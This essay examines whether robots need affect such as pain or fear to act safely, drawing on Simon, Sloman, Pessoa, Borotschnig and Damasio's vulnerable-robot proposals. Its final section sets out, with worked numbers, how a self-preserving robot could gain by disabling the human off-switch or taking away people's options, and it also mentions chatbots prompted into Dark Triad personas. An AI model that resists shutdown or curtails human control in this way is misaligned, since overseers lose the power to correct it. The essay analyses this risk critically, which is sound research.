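# Embodied cognition and whether robots need affect to act safely

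## What embodiment, affect and safe action mean, and what is disputed

Embodied cognition is a family of theories in which thinking depends on having a body and acting with it. Affect plays a large role in some of them. It includes states such as pain, fear, hunger and moods, which mark things as good or bad for an agent and push it to act. These theories raise the question of whether a robot that moves among people and objects needs something like pain or fear to act safely, or whether sensors, rules and careful engineering are enough.

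Capek (1923), *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, is the English version of the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", and it already raises the question of whether robots need affect to act safely. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers out of synthetic living matter. Its head of physiology, Dr. Gall, tells a visitor that he is making pain nerves for them, because a robot that feels no pain will put its hand into a machine and break a finger without minding. Pain would be "an automatic protection against damage". When the visitor asks whether this will make the robots happier, Gall answers that they will be less happy but technically more perfect. Ten years later in the play, the robots revolt and kill all but one human.

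A play is not evidence, but this one separates some things that later arguments tend to conflate. Gall wants robots to feel pain so that they protect their fingers, and nobody in the scene suggests that pain will make them gentler with people. In the second act, a robot called Radius flinches when pricked with a needle and trembles when threatened with destruction, yet he wants to be master over people. Gall blames the revolt on a later change he made to the "irritability" of a few hundred robots. The business manager replies that Gall changed only one robot in a million, and blames the number of robots instead. Obedient robots are dangerous in the play as well as frightened ones. Governments have been using robots as soldiers, and a newspaper reports that these have killed more than seven hundred thousand citizens, evidently on their commander's orders.

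### The versions of embodied cognition

Theories of embodied cognition oppose the view that the mind is a computer. On that view, the senses turn stimuli into symbols, and the brain transforms the symbols by rules and produces a sentence, a decision or a movement. The body supplies the input and carries out the output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes the opposition to this view as a research programme with three themes. The first is that a creature's body limits the concepts it can form, so a creature with a different body would understand its surroundings differently. The second is that cognitive science should replace symbols and rules with other tools. The third and most ambitious is that the body is literally part of the thinking system, as baking powder is part of a scone. On the older view, the body is an outside cause of thinking, as the oven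 is an outside cause of the scone.

Another common sorting goes by four words that begin with "e". Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, apply all four to a blind person finding the way with a white cane. The skill is embodied, because it depends on the arm: after an operation that shortened the arm, the person would have to learn it again. It is extended, because the cane is an essential part of it. It is embedded, because tactile markings in stations and streets support it from outside. And it is enacted, because sweeping the cane about is what opens up new possibilities for perceiving and acting. Newen and Gallagher also divide the embodied thesis into a weak form, which looks only to the brain areas that handle sensing and movement, and a strong form, which brings in posture, anatomy, the gut and affect. (These labels are unconnected with the weak and strong claims about robots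 defined below.)

Only some of these versions give affect a role. Strong embodiment explicitly includes it. Weak embodiment can include pain and hunger as the brain's representations of the body's condition. The embedded and extended theses are about tools and surroundings and don't require affect. Enactivism is divided on the question. Its sensorimotor strand explains perception by how sensations change as the perceiver moves, which doesn't require affect. Its autopoietic ("self-producing") strand takes the mind to be an enriched form of the processes by which a living thing keeps itself going. If that is right, some things are good or bad for an organism before it thinks about anything.

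A robot can therefore be thoroughly embodied without having affect. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built one such robot, Allen, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Brooks wired Allen's sensors directly to three competing layers of behaviour, Avoid, Wander and Explore, with no central model of the room. When Allen met an obstacle, Avoid took over, stopped the robot and turned it. Allen could cope with its surroundings, but no layer dealt with its internal condition.

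Herrera Pérez, Moffat and Ziemke, in *Emotions as a bridge to the environment*, take up a proposal for an "internal robotics", which would model how a robot's internal physiology and control system affect each other. A related term, internal embodiment, means a system's continuous monitoring of its own states, as opposed to its interactions with the outside world.

Barrett and Stout (2024), in *Minds in movement*, report the criticism that the core premises of embodied cognition are either too vague or not new, and add that the success of deep-learning systems without bodies has strengthened the criticism. There are also doubts about whether some of the field's most-cited experiments replicate. Fluent language from a system without a body counts against the idea that all cognition needs a body, but it is much less relevant to whether a machine can work safely beside a stove.

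### A robot arm and a hot pan

Suppose a robot arm grips a 200 °C frying pan. A sensor measures the temperature, but the reading is only a number, and a program could record it and keep gripping.

The number takes on valence, the good or bad side of an affective state, once the system treats it as bad and acts accordingly. Affect is the general term for such states. An emotion is an episode of affect directed at something, usually with some mix of bodily change, expression, judgement and readiness to act. Fear of the pan is an emotion, while a gloomy mood is affect that need not be about anything.

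Functional affect is an internal state that steers behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not anything is felt. In the arm it might be a variable that rises sharply when the fingertips burn and takes ten minutes to fade. While it stays high, the arm moves slowly near the stove, checks the temperature of things before gripping them and puts off less urgent jobs. Feeling is affect that is consciously experienced, as it would be if the burn hurt the arm. Someone could watch the arm behave cautiously and still not know whether it felt anything.

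How much of this counts as an emotion depends partly on how emotion is defined. Newen and Gallagher consider the humanoid robot Sophia in front of an aggressive dog, using a theory that identifies an emotion by seven kinds of feature. Sophia's builders could give it a tendency to flee or freeze, a frightened face, a spoken judgement that the dog is dangerous, and a camera that fixes on the dog. It would still lack bodily arousal and conscious experience, and the seventh feature, the way social setting shapes fear, is hard to apply to a robot. Newen and Gallagher suggest that one might call the result a new type of emotion, without arousal or consciousness. For safety, what the robot's state is called matters less than which features it has. The tendency to flee or freeze keeps the robot away from the dog, and engineers can already build it.

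Homeostasis means keeping internal variables, such as temperature or energy, within the range a system needs to go on working. A robot arm that cools its own motors before they seize is closer to the biological meaning than a wall thermostat, which holds a room at 20 °C but would itself keep working in a cold room.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent acts and receives a numerical reward *r*. Over many trials it adjusts how it chooses actions to raise the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the designer awards 10 points for moving the pan and deducts 50 for burnt fingertips. If the chance that the pan is hot is *p*, grabbing it is worth 10 − 50*p* points on average. An arm that gets nothing for waiting will then learn to grab any pan with less than a one-in-five chance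 of being hot. A large enough reward will outweigh a penalty of this kind. The penalty also affects behavior mainly through training. Once engineers freeze the trained network and install it, the arm may no longer receive a reward signal and may act only on the habits that the reward produced.

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and instructions, such as "put the pan in the sink", into robot movements. Hot and cold pans can look identical on camera. Unless the builders also feed in temperature readings from the robot's fingertips, the network receives no signal that could serve the function of pain.

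### Three claims about what safety needs

People who hold that robots need affect may mean different things. The weak claim is that safe action needs internal signals that flag danger and can override the current goal. A simple cut-out that makes a robot arm let go and back off above 60 °C, whatever the task, provides such a signal. Brooks's Avoid layer comes close to this, and so does a safety-rated function, such as a scanner that halts the arm when somebody steps within reach. Engineers build and test these protective functions to a set level of reliability and keep them separate from the robot's main software.

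If devices like these count, the weak claim is hardly controversial, and ordinary engineering already meets it. The disagreement is over whether fixed limits are enough in an untidy place such as a kitchen, or whether the signal has to be graded, change with experience and influence everything the robot does. Pessoa (2017), in *Do Intelligent Robots Need Emotion?*, takes the second view and argues that designers should merge emotion with every part of a robot's architecture instead of adding it as a component. This directly conflicts with the practice of keeping protective functions separate, which has a good rationale, because a stop that nothing else can interfere with is far easier to test.

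The middle claim is that the signals must arise from the robot's own need to keep itself intact. The cut-out does not qualify, because an engineer picked 60 °C and that limit would stay the same whatever the fingers were made of. A second arm might track the wear on its own fingertips, motors and seals, have to keep them within range to go on working, and learn from its own deterioration which contacts to avoid. If its rubber fingertips were replaced with steel ones, it would in time tolerate hotter pans without anyone changing a setting. This arm's danger signal would come from its need to maintain itself. *On the Role of Emotion in Embodied Cognitive Architectures* leans towards this claim, since it grounds emotion in homeostatic regulation of the body, as does the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's proposal for feeling machines. But the paper calls affect "useful" to brains and robots, which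 is a weaker claim than calling it necessary.

The strong claim is that those signals must be felt. The second arm meets the middle condition but may still feel nothing when it burns. The strong claim implies that such an arm would sooner or later act less safely than one that feels pain. If the two behaved alike in every situation, feeling would add nothing to safety. A defender can reply that no arm without feeling could match one with feeling in every situation. That is a claim about what engineers can build, and it is hard to test while there is no agreed way to tell whether a machine feels. The strong claim also does not entail the middle one, since someone could think that danger signals must be felt but can come from any source. Theories that trace feeling to the upkeep of a living body combine the two claims.

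### Safety for the robot and safety for people

"Safe" is ambiguous too. It can refer to the robot's own integrity, which Gall's pain nerves were meant to protect, or to the safety of people nearby. The two overlap when one event threatens both. A hard collision, for example, may damage a robot's arm and injure the person it hits, so an arm that avoids collisions to protect itself will also prevent some injuries.

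The overlap between protecting the robot and protecting people is far from complete. An arm with steel fingertips can hold a pan at 200 °C without harm and pass it, with the handle just as hot, to somebody's bare hand. A signal tied only to the arm's own condition would give no warning. Similarly, a push that leaves no mark on a metal casing can break a finger. The two kinds of safety can also conflict. If an arm with heat-sensitive fingertips is holding a pan of hot oil above a child, a reflex to let go would save the fingertips but pour the oil on the child, so the safe action is to hold on and accept the damage.

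None of the three claims specifies whose safety it concerns. The weak claim can easily cover the safety of people, because a designer can attach the overriding signal to anything a sensor can detect, including a person's distance from the arm or the force of a contact. The middle claim's signals concern the robot itself, so its defenders also need to explain how a robot's care for itself would lead to care for others. The strong claim has the same problem, because pain in the arm also concerns the robot's own body.

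Several kinds of evidence bear on these disputes, and each can show something different. Theoretical arguments can establish that an agent with little time or conflicting goals needs some way to interrupt what it is doing, though perhaps not that only affect could provide it. Studies of people who lack pain or fear show what a human body loses without them, but the findings apply to machines only as far as machines resemble us. In simulation, researchers can run the same agent with and without a danger signal and measure the difference, though simulated worlds are simpler than real ones. Experiments with laboratory robots add real heat, friction and breakage. Experiments with robots run by language models test whether a system with broad knowledge and no bodily needs can recognise danger and act on it. A good safety record among deployed robots without affect would be direct evidence against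 any claim that affect is necessary, at least in the settings where they work. Studies of the people around robots can show whether the most important pain signal might be one the robot reads from somebody else.

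## Arguments from time pressure and competing goals

The best-known argument that an agent short of time needs something like emotion began as a theory about people. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser criticised computer models of thinking for having no emotions and pursuing one goal at a time, whereas almost everything people do serves several motives at once. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who built such models, largely accepted the criticism and tried to show how emotion could fit into them in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). The paper is explicitly about human behaviour rather than what computers can do, so applying it to robots requires a further step in the argument.

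### Simon's interrupt

Simon starts by assuming that the mind is a serial processor, meaning that it does only a few things at a time. In a tenth of a second, roughly the time a simple reflex takes, it can work on about seven familiar items. This is partly because when many parts of a system work at once and depend on each other, something has to coordinate them, and that coordinator will itself work serially.

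A mind that works on one goal at a time can still serve many goals. It can queue them, finishing one before starting the next, if it has rules for when to stop. Simon lists four such rules: stop when the goal is achieved, when the result is good enough, when the time is used up, or when every method has failed. The mind can also combine several goals into one, as when a person wants a dinner that is legally obtained and eaten with a knife and fork. Queuing works as long as the goals together need only a small part of the available time and each one arises well before it becomes critical. Hunger, for example, has to start long before starvation. Simon says explicitly that none of this requires emotion.

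In a mild environment, a new goal can wait until the current one is finished, but some events, such as a stone thrown at the organism, require an immediate response. An organism that has to meet such deadlines needs an interrupt system, for which Simon sets two requirements. Some processing must run all the time, or nearly so, to notice when conditions call for a change. That process must also be able to set aside the current activity, either for good or until the emergency is over. Simon names three sources of interruption: outside events, such as a loud noise; bodily needs, such as a falling store of water; and memories that cause anxiety.

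Simon introduces emotion only at this point. Sudden, intense stimuli replace a person's current goals with new ones, arouse the body and cause feelings. He treats the replacement of goals as the core of emotional behaviour and largely ignores the rest, assuming that the feelings come from the bodily arousal. His argument shows that an agent of this kind needs an interrupt, and he then identifies the interrupt in people with emotion. It doesn't follow that every interrupt is an emotion. Nobody would use the word fear for one of Simon's own examples, in which EPAM, a computer model of rote learning, could stop studying one nonsense syllable when the apparatus turned to the next.

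The argument still applies to modern robots that can run many computations at once, because more computing power removes only some of the limits. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) distinguishes internal limits, such as how many plans a person can assess together, from external ones, such as not being able to be in two places at once. A robot holding a pot with both hands has an external limit however many processors it has, so it will sometimes have to stop one job to do another.

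Simon's less-cited remarks on learning are also relevant to robots. A novice cyclist who tries to talk while riding keeps breaking off to look at the road, but a skilled one has merged the two tasks and rarely needs to. Emotional behaviour therefore fades as a situation becomes familiar, and it should be most common where things change fast and unpredictably. Simon adds that the most active and consequential part of a human's environment is other people. If the same is true of robots, a robot in a family kitchen needs many more interrupts than one in a fenced factory cell, where designers can plan for nearly everything.

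### Emotion as a side effect

In *Why robots will have emotions*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher (1981) apply this line of thought to machines. They describe emotions as complex processes that arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact. Fulfilling or violating a motive, even in imagination, can disturb the processes that other motives have started. Understanding emotion therefore requires studying how a whole mind fits together, including whatever generates its motives.

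Simon treats emotion as a mechanism with a job, whereas Sloman and Croucher treat it as something that happens in a system whose mechanisms have other jobs. In *Emotions*, a message to an online discussion group, Sloman (1990) credits Simon with the key idea and writes that the mechanisms a limited agent needs in a complex, unpredictable world "INCIDENTALLY" make it capable of emotional states. Suppose a robot has had a near miss with a child and has gone back to chopping carrots. The goal of checking on the child keeps interrupting the chopping, although the child left the house an hour ago. This fretting is an unintended side effect of the mechanism that lets urgent goals interrupt other tasks, and here it makes the robot worse at its work.

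Others have read the 1981 paper as making a stronger claim. *Analysis of a model of emotions* counts Sloman and Croucher among theorists who hold that a machine with limited power and knowledge "would also have to be emotional in order to survive". In Sloman's own summary, survival requires the mechanisms, which produce emotions as a by-product. If that is right, a designer concerned with safety has no reason to aim for emotions and some reason to limit them.

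Sloman also distinguishes having an emotion from feeling it, since feeling it would require extra machinery for self-monitoring. The full human range of emotions, including nausea, would require a body like ours or a simulation of one. But he thinks a nearly disembodied intelligence could be excited about a mathematical discovery and disappointed when it failed. Sloman acknowledges that this view conflicts with embodied cognition, and he calls the demand that symbols be grounded in the physical world largely a red herring.

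### Boiling water and a child

Suppose a household robot is carrying a pot of boiling water to a sink three metres away at half a metre per second. A child comes in through a door beside the sink and runs straight towards the robot at two metres per second. They will collide in 1.2 seconds, but the robot needs six seconds to reach the sink. A robot that finished one goal before considering the next would therefore scald the child.

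The robot first has to notice the child, so part of the system must keep checking the room while the rest is busy with the pot. The robot also has to register that the moving object is a child, that the child's path crosses its own and that the water is hot. A camera may not show the heat, so the robot may have to remember that the pot has just come off the stove.

The robot must then stop driving to the sink and any planning for dinner, while still gripping the pot, holding it level and keeping its balance. It must also brake gradually, because when a pot slows down, the water climbs its front wall by roughly half the pot's width times the deceleration divided by gravity. In a pot 24 cm wide, a stop within a tenth of a second raises the water about 6 cm, and a stop spread over half a second raises it a little over 1 cm, or perhaps twice that with the slosh. If the rim is 4 cm above the water,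 the emergency stop that would be safest for an empty-handed robot spills boiling water over the front. If the robot takes 0.2 seconds to notice the child and half a second to brake, it has about 0.7 seconds left to swing the pot away over the counter.

Finally, the robot's priorities have to change. Keeping the pot level was a side condition, but it now outranks the main goal of reaching the sink, which hardly matters any more. Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish a goal's importance, which is how much it matters, from its terminal urgency, which is how little time remains before it is too late. Since working these out properly takes time, they propose a quick, rough estimate of both, called insistence, and a filter that lets through only goals insistent enough to deserve attention. The filter's threshold can vary. It should be high while the robot carries boiling water, so that a doorbell or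 a half-empty battery doesn't distract the robot, but the child must still get its attention. Beaudoin and Sloman assume that such a filter will sometimes make mistakes.

Their own test case was a simulated nursery. A "nursemaid" program, fixed in place outside it, looks after robot babies that can fall into ditches, run out of battery, fall ill or hit one another when crowded. Simple robot nannies report problems, and the nursemaid decides which to deal with. The design was still being programmed in 1991, so it provides no results. But it shows that urgent motives need not concern the agent's own survival, because the ditches and fights threaten the babies, not the nursemaid.

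### Appraisals stored with memories

In the kitchen, something has to judge within a fraction of a second that the situation is bad. *Emotions in Artificial Intelligence* (Borotschnig, 2025) proposes a way to do this without simulating what might happen next. Building on Simon, it treats emotions as rules of thumb for assessing a situation and choosing an action when there is no time to reason it through.

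The robot would keep a memory of past episodes and store an emotional tag with each, such as a list of numbers between 0 and 1 for fear, joy and other emotions. In a new situation, it checks its current needs, such as energy, and computes emotions from them. It then retrieves the most similar past episodes and combines their tags with the need-based emotions. The robot uses the combined state to propose actions, which a slower planner may review. After acting, it compares the outcome with its prediction and stores the new episode with an updated tag.

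Borotschnig leaves open how the robot should combine the emotional tags from past episodes. One simple way is to average them, weighted by how similar each episode is to the present scene. Suppose the robot once spilled soup when a dog ran in, and tagged that episode 0.8 for fear. It has also carried a pot across an empty kitchen, and tagged that episode 0. If the present scene resembles the first episode at 0.9 and the second at 0.3, the robot's fear level is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0) ÷ 1.2, or 0.6. That might be enough to make it brake before it has reasoned about the risk of scalding.

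The design's weakness is in preventing a first accident. If a robot has carried boiling water two hundred times without incident, its memories will lead it to carry on when it meets a running child, unless something in them resembles that situation. Its needs won't stop it either, since they don't include the child's safety unless a designer adds it. Borotschnig does consider an "emotional conscience", in which antisocial behaviour would put the system into a negative state, and warns that impulsive responses can make a system brittle in fast-changing or hostile surroundings. The design exists only as a thought experiment in pseudocode, so there is no evidence yet on how often the robot would stop in time.

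Borotschnig firmly maintains that such a system would feel nothing. The design is far simpler than anything that would be conscious under leading theories of consciousness, and Borotschnig uses it to argue that emotional behaviour can occur without emotional experience, which would make "affective zombies" possible. The argument depends on consciousness needing a certain kind of complexity, and Borotschnig concedes that nobody agrees on what kind. But someone who holds the strong claim, that danger signals must be felt, would have to explain what this robot would get wrong because it feels nothing. Some of the support for the biological side of the proposal comes from patients with brain damage, and Sloman disputes that kind of inference.

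### A module or the whole architecture

In Borotschnig's program, the emotional state is a separate set of variables that other parts consult. This is close to the design Pessoa opposes, in which an added emotion module influences some other parts of the system, perhaps to make decisions more urgent. Pessoa considers it "too limited" even to treat emotion as a general bias that boosts one perception or plan over another. In the brain, emotion interlocks with perception, thought, motivation and action, so Pessoa concludes that a robot's architecture should be "strongly non-modular", with every component influencing emotional and motivational variables and being influenced by them.

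With a module, the kitchen robot's vision system detects a child, the module raises a fear variable, and the planner slows the robot down. A designer who followed Pessoa would instead build what matters into each part from the start. Carrying hot water would change where the cameras look and how small a movement the vision system flags. The robot would avoid the space near the door where it could, and its hands would allow less tilt. Its plans would also affect what it treats as significant, so a noise in the hall would matter less if it planned to put the pot down. Such a robot might already be moving slowly past the door when the child came in, which gives it an advantage over a robot that waits for an alarm, much like the one Simon's skilled cyclist has over the novice.

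Letting every component affect every other makes faults harder to trace. With ten components, this design has 45 pairs to check, while a central module needs only ten connections. The argument for integration also moves quickly from brains to machines. Pessoa treats the question of whether robots need emotion as settled, and *Emotion in Future Intelligent Machines* (2020) likewise starts from findings that emotion and cognition are inseparable in people. But engineers have a reason to keep functions separate that played no part in evolution, which is to make them easier to test. The brain shows that one capable system works through integration, but not that a robot must, although a robot meant to act like a human might benefit from copying it.

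### Interrupting without emotion

Engineers have built interrupts for decades without using emotion. Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that in the mid-1980s most researchers thought a mobile robot should sense, then plan, then execute. In a kitchen, however, the world may have changed by the time the plan is ready. Brooks (1985), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, replaced the sequence with layers that run in parallel, as in the robot Allen, and planned to add higher layers that would build maps and reason about tasks. Higher layers can suppress the output of lower layers, which keep running.

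Brooks lists multiple goals as the first requirement for a mobile robot, so his design addresses the problem Simon posed. Its avoidance layer is always running, which meets the requirement of constant noticing, and can change what the robot is doing without waiting for a plan. The design has no part that represents fear, and it ran on a real robot that wandered around a laboratory.

Layered control handles changes of priority less well. Course notes from the University of Auckland describe a robot that clears small objects from a floor using numbered behaviours, where a higher number suppresses a lower one. The notes acknowledge that the scheme needs refining, and raise the question of what should happen if a touch sensor fires while the robot is heading for an object. The boiling water example is a harder case. Whether the robot should stop hard, stop gently or keep moving depends on what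 it is holding and who is coming, and a fixed ranking can't express that. Later designs put a slow planner above the fast reactions, with a layer between them that chooses which reactions are active.

Real-time scheduling, which lets computers in cars and aircraft share a processor among urgent tasks, deals with time pressure more exactly. Under one common rule, the processor always runs the task with the nearest deadline, interrupting any other. If each task *i* needs *C* milliseconds of computing every *T* milliseconds, and the tasks don't make each other wait, they all meet their deadlines as long as the fractions *C*/*T* add up to no more than 1. Suppose the kitchen robot's balance control needs 2 ms in every 10 and its check for people needs 30 ms in every 100. Together they take half the processor's time, and the robot can use the other half to plan dinner without missing a check. Simon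 anticipated this when he wrote that rapid time-sharing on a serial processor could do the noticing.

A robot's scheduler needs an appraisal of the scene to establish, for example, that a child and a pot of boiling water leave 1.2 seconds to act. This need is the best argument that defenders of emotion have, but ordinary engineering can also meet it. The robot might multiply the estimated chance of a collision by a severity that its designers have set, high for boiling water and low for a cushion, then divide by the time remaining and rank its goals by the result. Designers can't list every hazard in a home in advance, so the estimates would have to be partly learned, and calling the appraisal fear wouldn't make them more accurate.

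### Whether the dispute is about a word

Some of the disagreement is only about the word "emotion". A priority score that makes a robot drop its task and protect a child arguably qualifies as functional affect, so an engineer who says the robot has no emotions and a psychologist who says it does may be describing the same program. Removing the word "emotion" from Simon's two requirements would not change what a designer has to build. The same is true of Sloman's account, in which emotions are incidental.

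The other two proposals require more than a scheduler. Borotschnig's robot needs a memory of tagged episodes, and Pessoa's needs different wiring throughout. Fear also outlasts the emergency, whereas a pure interrupt ends when the child has left the room. A robot that stayed cautious for the next ten minutes would be better prepared if the child ran back in, though an engineer could add that caution with a timer. Whether lingering, graded, far-reaching states prevent more accidents than sharp interrupts with good appraisal is a question about mechanism, which can be answered by building both kinds of robot and counting their accidents.

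These arguments support the weak claim, for the safety of people as well as of the robot. An agent with several goals and little time needs signals that flag danger and override what it is doing. The example shows that these signals must override only some of its actions, because a signal that halts everything can cause the injury. The same reasoning does not support the strong claim, because Simon sets feelings aside, Sloman assigns them to additional machinery, and Borotschnig's design is meant to work without them.

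Time pressure gives the middle claim little more support. Of Simon's sources of interruption, only bodily needs resemble a robot's need to keep itself intact, and the running child is an outside event. If anything, the robot's own upkeep adds a competing goal in that kitchen, since a robot with a nearly flat battery urgently needs to recharge, and the filter has to hold that goal back until the pot is safely down. A defender of the middle claim would have to argue that a machine with nothing of its own at stake will appraise such scenes badly, and time pressure alone doesn't show that.

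## Arguments that a robot needs a vulnerable body of its own

In four papers since 2019, Antonio Damasio and various colleagues have argued that a machine with nothing of its own at stake will make bad decisions. The argument resembles the hypothesis Damasio is best known for, that bodily feelings guide people's decisions. The first paper is mainly about making robots more capable. The later ones are increasingly about stopping machines from harming people, a goal that is harder to derive from a robot's concern for itself.

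### Homeostasis and soft materials

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, criticize engineers' view of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, because someone has to supply the goals, and at present the designer does. They think an agent in an unpredictable world should have an overarching goal of its own, self-preservation. The robot would maintain its own homeostasis and judge actions by their effect on its internal conditions.

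Small knocks don't harm a conventional robot's metal casing, and technicians maintain its power and wiring. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains the argument that such a robot therefore doesn't need feelings to signal that something needs repair. Man and Damasio propose building robots from soft materials with embedded sensors instead. A cut in a soft skin could threaten the parts underneath, so the robot would have to notice it and respond. A neural network would connect these internal readings with what the robot sees and hears, and the robot might then find ways to protect itself that no programmer had foreseen.

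This is almost exactly the middle claim, but it concerns the robot's own safety. Man and Damasio expect their machines to have equivalents of feeling, to work better across a range of environments and to help researchers study consciousness, but they don't list the safety of bystanders as a benefit. Soft materials might still protect people for a reason unrelated to their argument, since a silicone arm hurts less than a steel one when it hits somebody.

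It is less clear whether the proposal also involves the strong claim. "Equivalents" of feeling could mean only functional affect. But as Closer to Truth presents his view, Damasio holds that an organism's feelings are conscious by nature, and that consciousness lets it act deliberately instead of blindly. Applying that view to robots leads to the strong claim.

Man and Damasio admit that stories about robots tend to end badly for the humans, and they address this danger with two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". They argue that if a robot had genuine feelings, an obligatory link between its feelings and other people's would make it behave ethically.

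### The comparison with sociopaths

In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group of ten that includes Man and Damasio, object that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising emotions and performing suitable responses. A care robot might detect pain in a patient's face and say something sympathetic without any change in its own condition. They compare this with sociopathy, in which a person can read other people's emotions without sharing them. They conclude that preventing sociopathic robots requires making machines that are artificially vulnerable and fully empathic.

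Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney has also compared companion chatbots to psychopaths, as reported in Cosmos' *The rise of emotional AI psychopaths and digisexuality*. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article for Damasio's university, Crable adds that human sociopaths at least fear repercussions for themselves, whereas AI has no pain or fear of death to inhibit it. Damasio tells Crable that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

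A robot without affect is only partly like a sociopath. If it treats a child's scream as one more sound to classify, it has no reason to stop unless somebody gives it one. But sociopaths are dangerous because they lack concern for others and also want things for themselves, such as money, status or revenge, and a robot without affect has no such wants. If designers gave it concern for itself before they could make its empathy reliable, it would become more like a sociopath.

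The misbehaviour Crable describes comes from chatbots. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student, finds it easy to prompt them into the "Dark Triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, while prompts in the opposite direction only make them neutral. Systems without feelings can therefore behave badly, but finding out whether vulnerability would improve them would require comparing a vulnerable model with an ordinary one. The chatbots may have learned these personas from villains in the human writing they were trained on.

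Crable describes one way to program the vulnerability. Internal variables would stand for the AI's "health", and undesired actions would upset them while good actions would stabilise them. A kitchen robot might lose 20 points of health for a near miss with a child. The near miss has not damaged the robot, but a designer has decided to count it as damage, much as an engineer picked 60 °C for the robot arm's cut-out. Such a penalty may well be a good idea, but it meets only the weak claim, not the middle one.

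### From mortality to care

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) try to show how care could develop without a designer prescribing it. They take two conditions from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. The first, "being-in-the-world", means that the agent is part of its environment, so the environment can change its sensors, its actuators (such as motors) and its policy (its rule for choosing actions). The second, "being-towards-death", means that the agent must act to avoid drifting towards states it can't recover from.

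They restate these conditions in reinforcement learning terms. A terminal state is one that no action leads out of. Integrity is the agent's ability to avoid terminal states, given the current state of its sensors, actuators and policy. Vulnerability is how much changes in those three raise the chance of a terminal state. A robot with one camera is more vulnerable than one with three, because a single splash of oil can blind it. The irreversibility of a change is proportional to the time and energy needed to undo it. Smashing a glass jar is much harder to reverse than taking off its lid, and entering a terminal state is infinitely irreversible.

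Empowerment is how much influence the agent's actions have over future states within some time horizon, plus how accurately the agent can predict what it will observe as a result. The usual formula covers the first part:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

Here *I*(*A*; *S*′) is the information, in bits, that the agent's actions *A* carry about the resulting state *S*′, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If nothing happens by chance, *E* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. A robot that can produce 16 arrangements of a kitchen within a minute has 4 bits of empowerment. If a jammed wheel reduces the 16 arrangements to 4, the robot has 2 bits. A wrecked robot can bring about only one state, so it has 0 bits.

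The argument from mortality to care begins with self-maintenance. To survive, a mortal agent must keep itself out of terminal states, which gives it a homeostatic drive. Since it can't foresee what it will need, its best long-run policy is to keep many options open, so it maximises empowerment. To do this, it needs a causal model of itself and its surroundings, including other agents, who can expand or reduce its options. Agents that pool resources and information often have more options together than separately, so protecting another agent's ability to act becomes a way of protecting one's own. An agent that coordinates reliably with others may also begin to treat them as extensions of itself and look after them accordingly.

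Affect arises from changes in the agent's predicted chance of keeping its integrity. Valence is positive when that chance rises and negative when it falls. Stress builds up when a negative prediction can't be resolved at once, and it prompts the agent to revise its policy or its model of the world. If oil on the camera cuts a robot's predicted chance of lasting the day from 99% to 90%, the valence is negative. A child running towards a pot of boiling water doesn't lower that chance unless the robot has learned that scalding a child leads to its own removal.

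### Weak links in the chain

Vulnerability alone doesn't make a machine try to preserve itself; a car can rust, but it does nothing to prevent it. Natural selection gave organisms their drive to survive, but designers have to program that drive into a robot or train the robot in an environment where it collects reward only while it is intact. Either method could work, but the goal would come from outside the robot, which Man and Damasio hoped to avoid. A soft physical body may also be unnecessary. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest simulating vulnerability with sensors that lose precision as a damage counter rises, motors that weaken and memories that vanish at random.

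The step from survival to empowerment is also weak. A robot at the top of a staircase can reach as many different states in the next second as one in the middle of a room, because lying broken at the bottom counts as a state. Empowerment reflects the danger only when it is calculated over a longer horizon. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of horizon changes behaviour significantly, but predictions over long horizons in a busy household are likely to be poor.

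The need to model other people is the most secure step in the argument, since a robot can't get much done in a shared kitchen without predicting who will move where. However, a robot could use accurate predictions to harm people as well as to help them. The 2023 paper calls an agent sociopathic if it models others accurately without sharing their feelings.

Accurate models are therefore not enough to make a robot care. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) reports simulations in which agents helped a partner only when the partner's condition directly affected their own, and not when they merely observed it. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this result in support, but the experimenters had built in the coupling. The widening of the self doesn't obviously supply what is missing, because it favours partners who are predictable and well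 coordinated. Toddlers are neither, and people with dementia may not be either, although eldercare is one of the uses Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind.

The cooperative step also depends on the agents being sufficiently interdependent, as Christov-Moore and colleagues state. Suppose a household robot has a 50% chance of lasting the year without human technicians and a 95% chance with them, and people have a 2% chance of switching it off for good. If it leaves people free, its chance of lasting the year is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%. This is far better than 50%, so it has good reason to keep them well. Now suppose a much stronger robot can repair itself and has a 99% chance of lasting the year alone. Living alongside people who can switch it off lowers this to about 97%, so on these numbers it gains by taking away their options.

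Even the dependent robot can raise its chance from 93% to 95% by keeping the technicians and disabling the switch. Dependence gives a robot a reason to preserve people's usefulness to it, but not their authority over it.

There are two possible replies. One is that even a strong agent cannot know what it will need later, so it should keep people around in case they turn out to be useful. That might justify preserving humanity as a resource, which is not what most people mean by care. The other is that an agent with experience of irreversibility will avoid drastic actions. Christov-Moore and colleagues think this could act as a guardrail, and it may be their most useful idea for human safety, because injuries such as burns are hard to undo. But if the agent measures irreversibility by its own lost options, it will give almost no weight to a child's burn and treat its own shutdown as infinitely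 bad. Designers could avoid this by penalising irreversible changes to anything in the room, but a robot with no stake in its own survival could follow the same rule.

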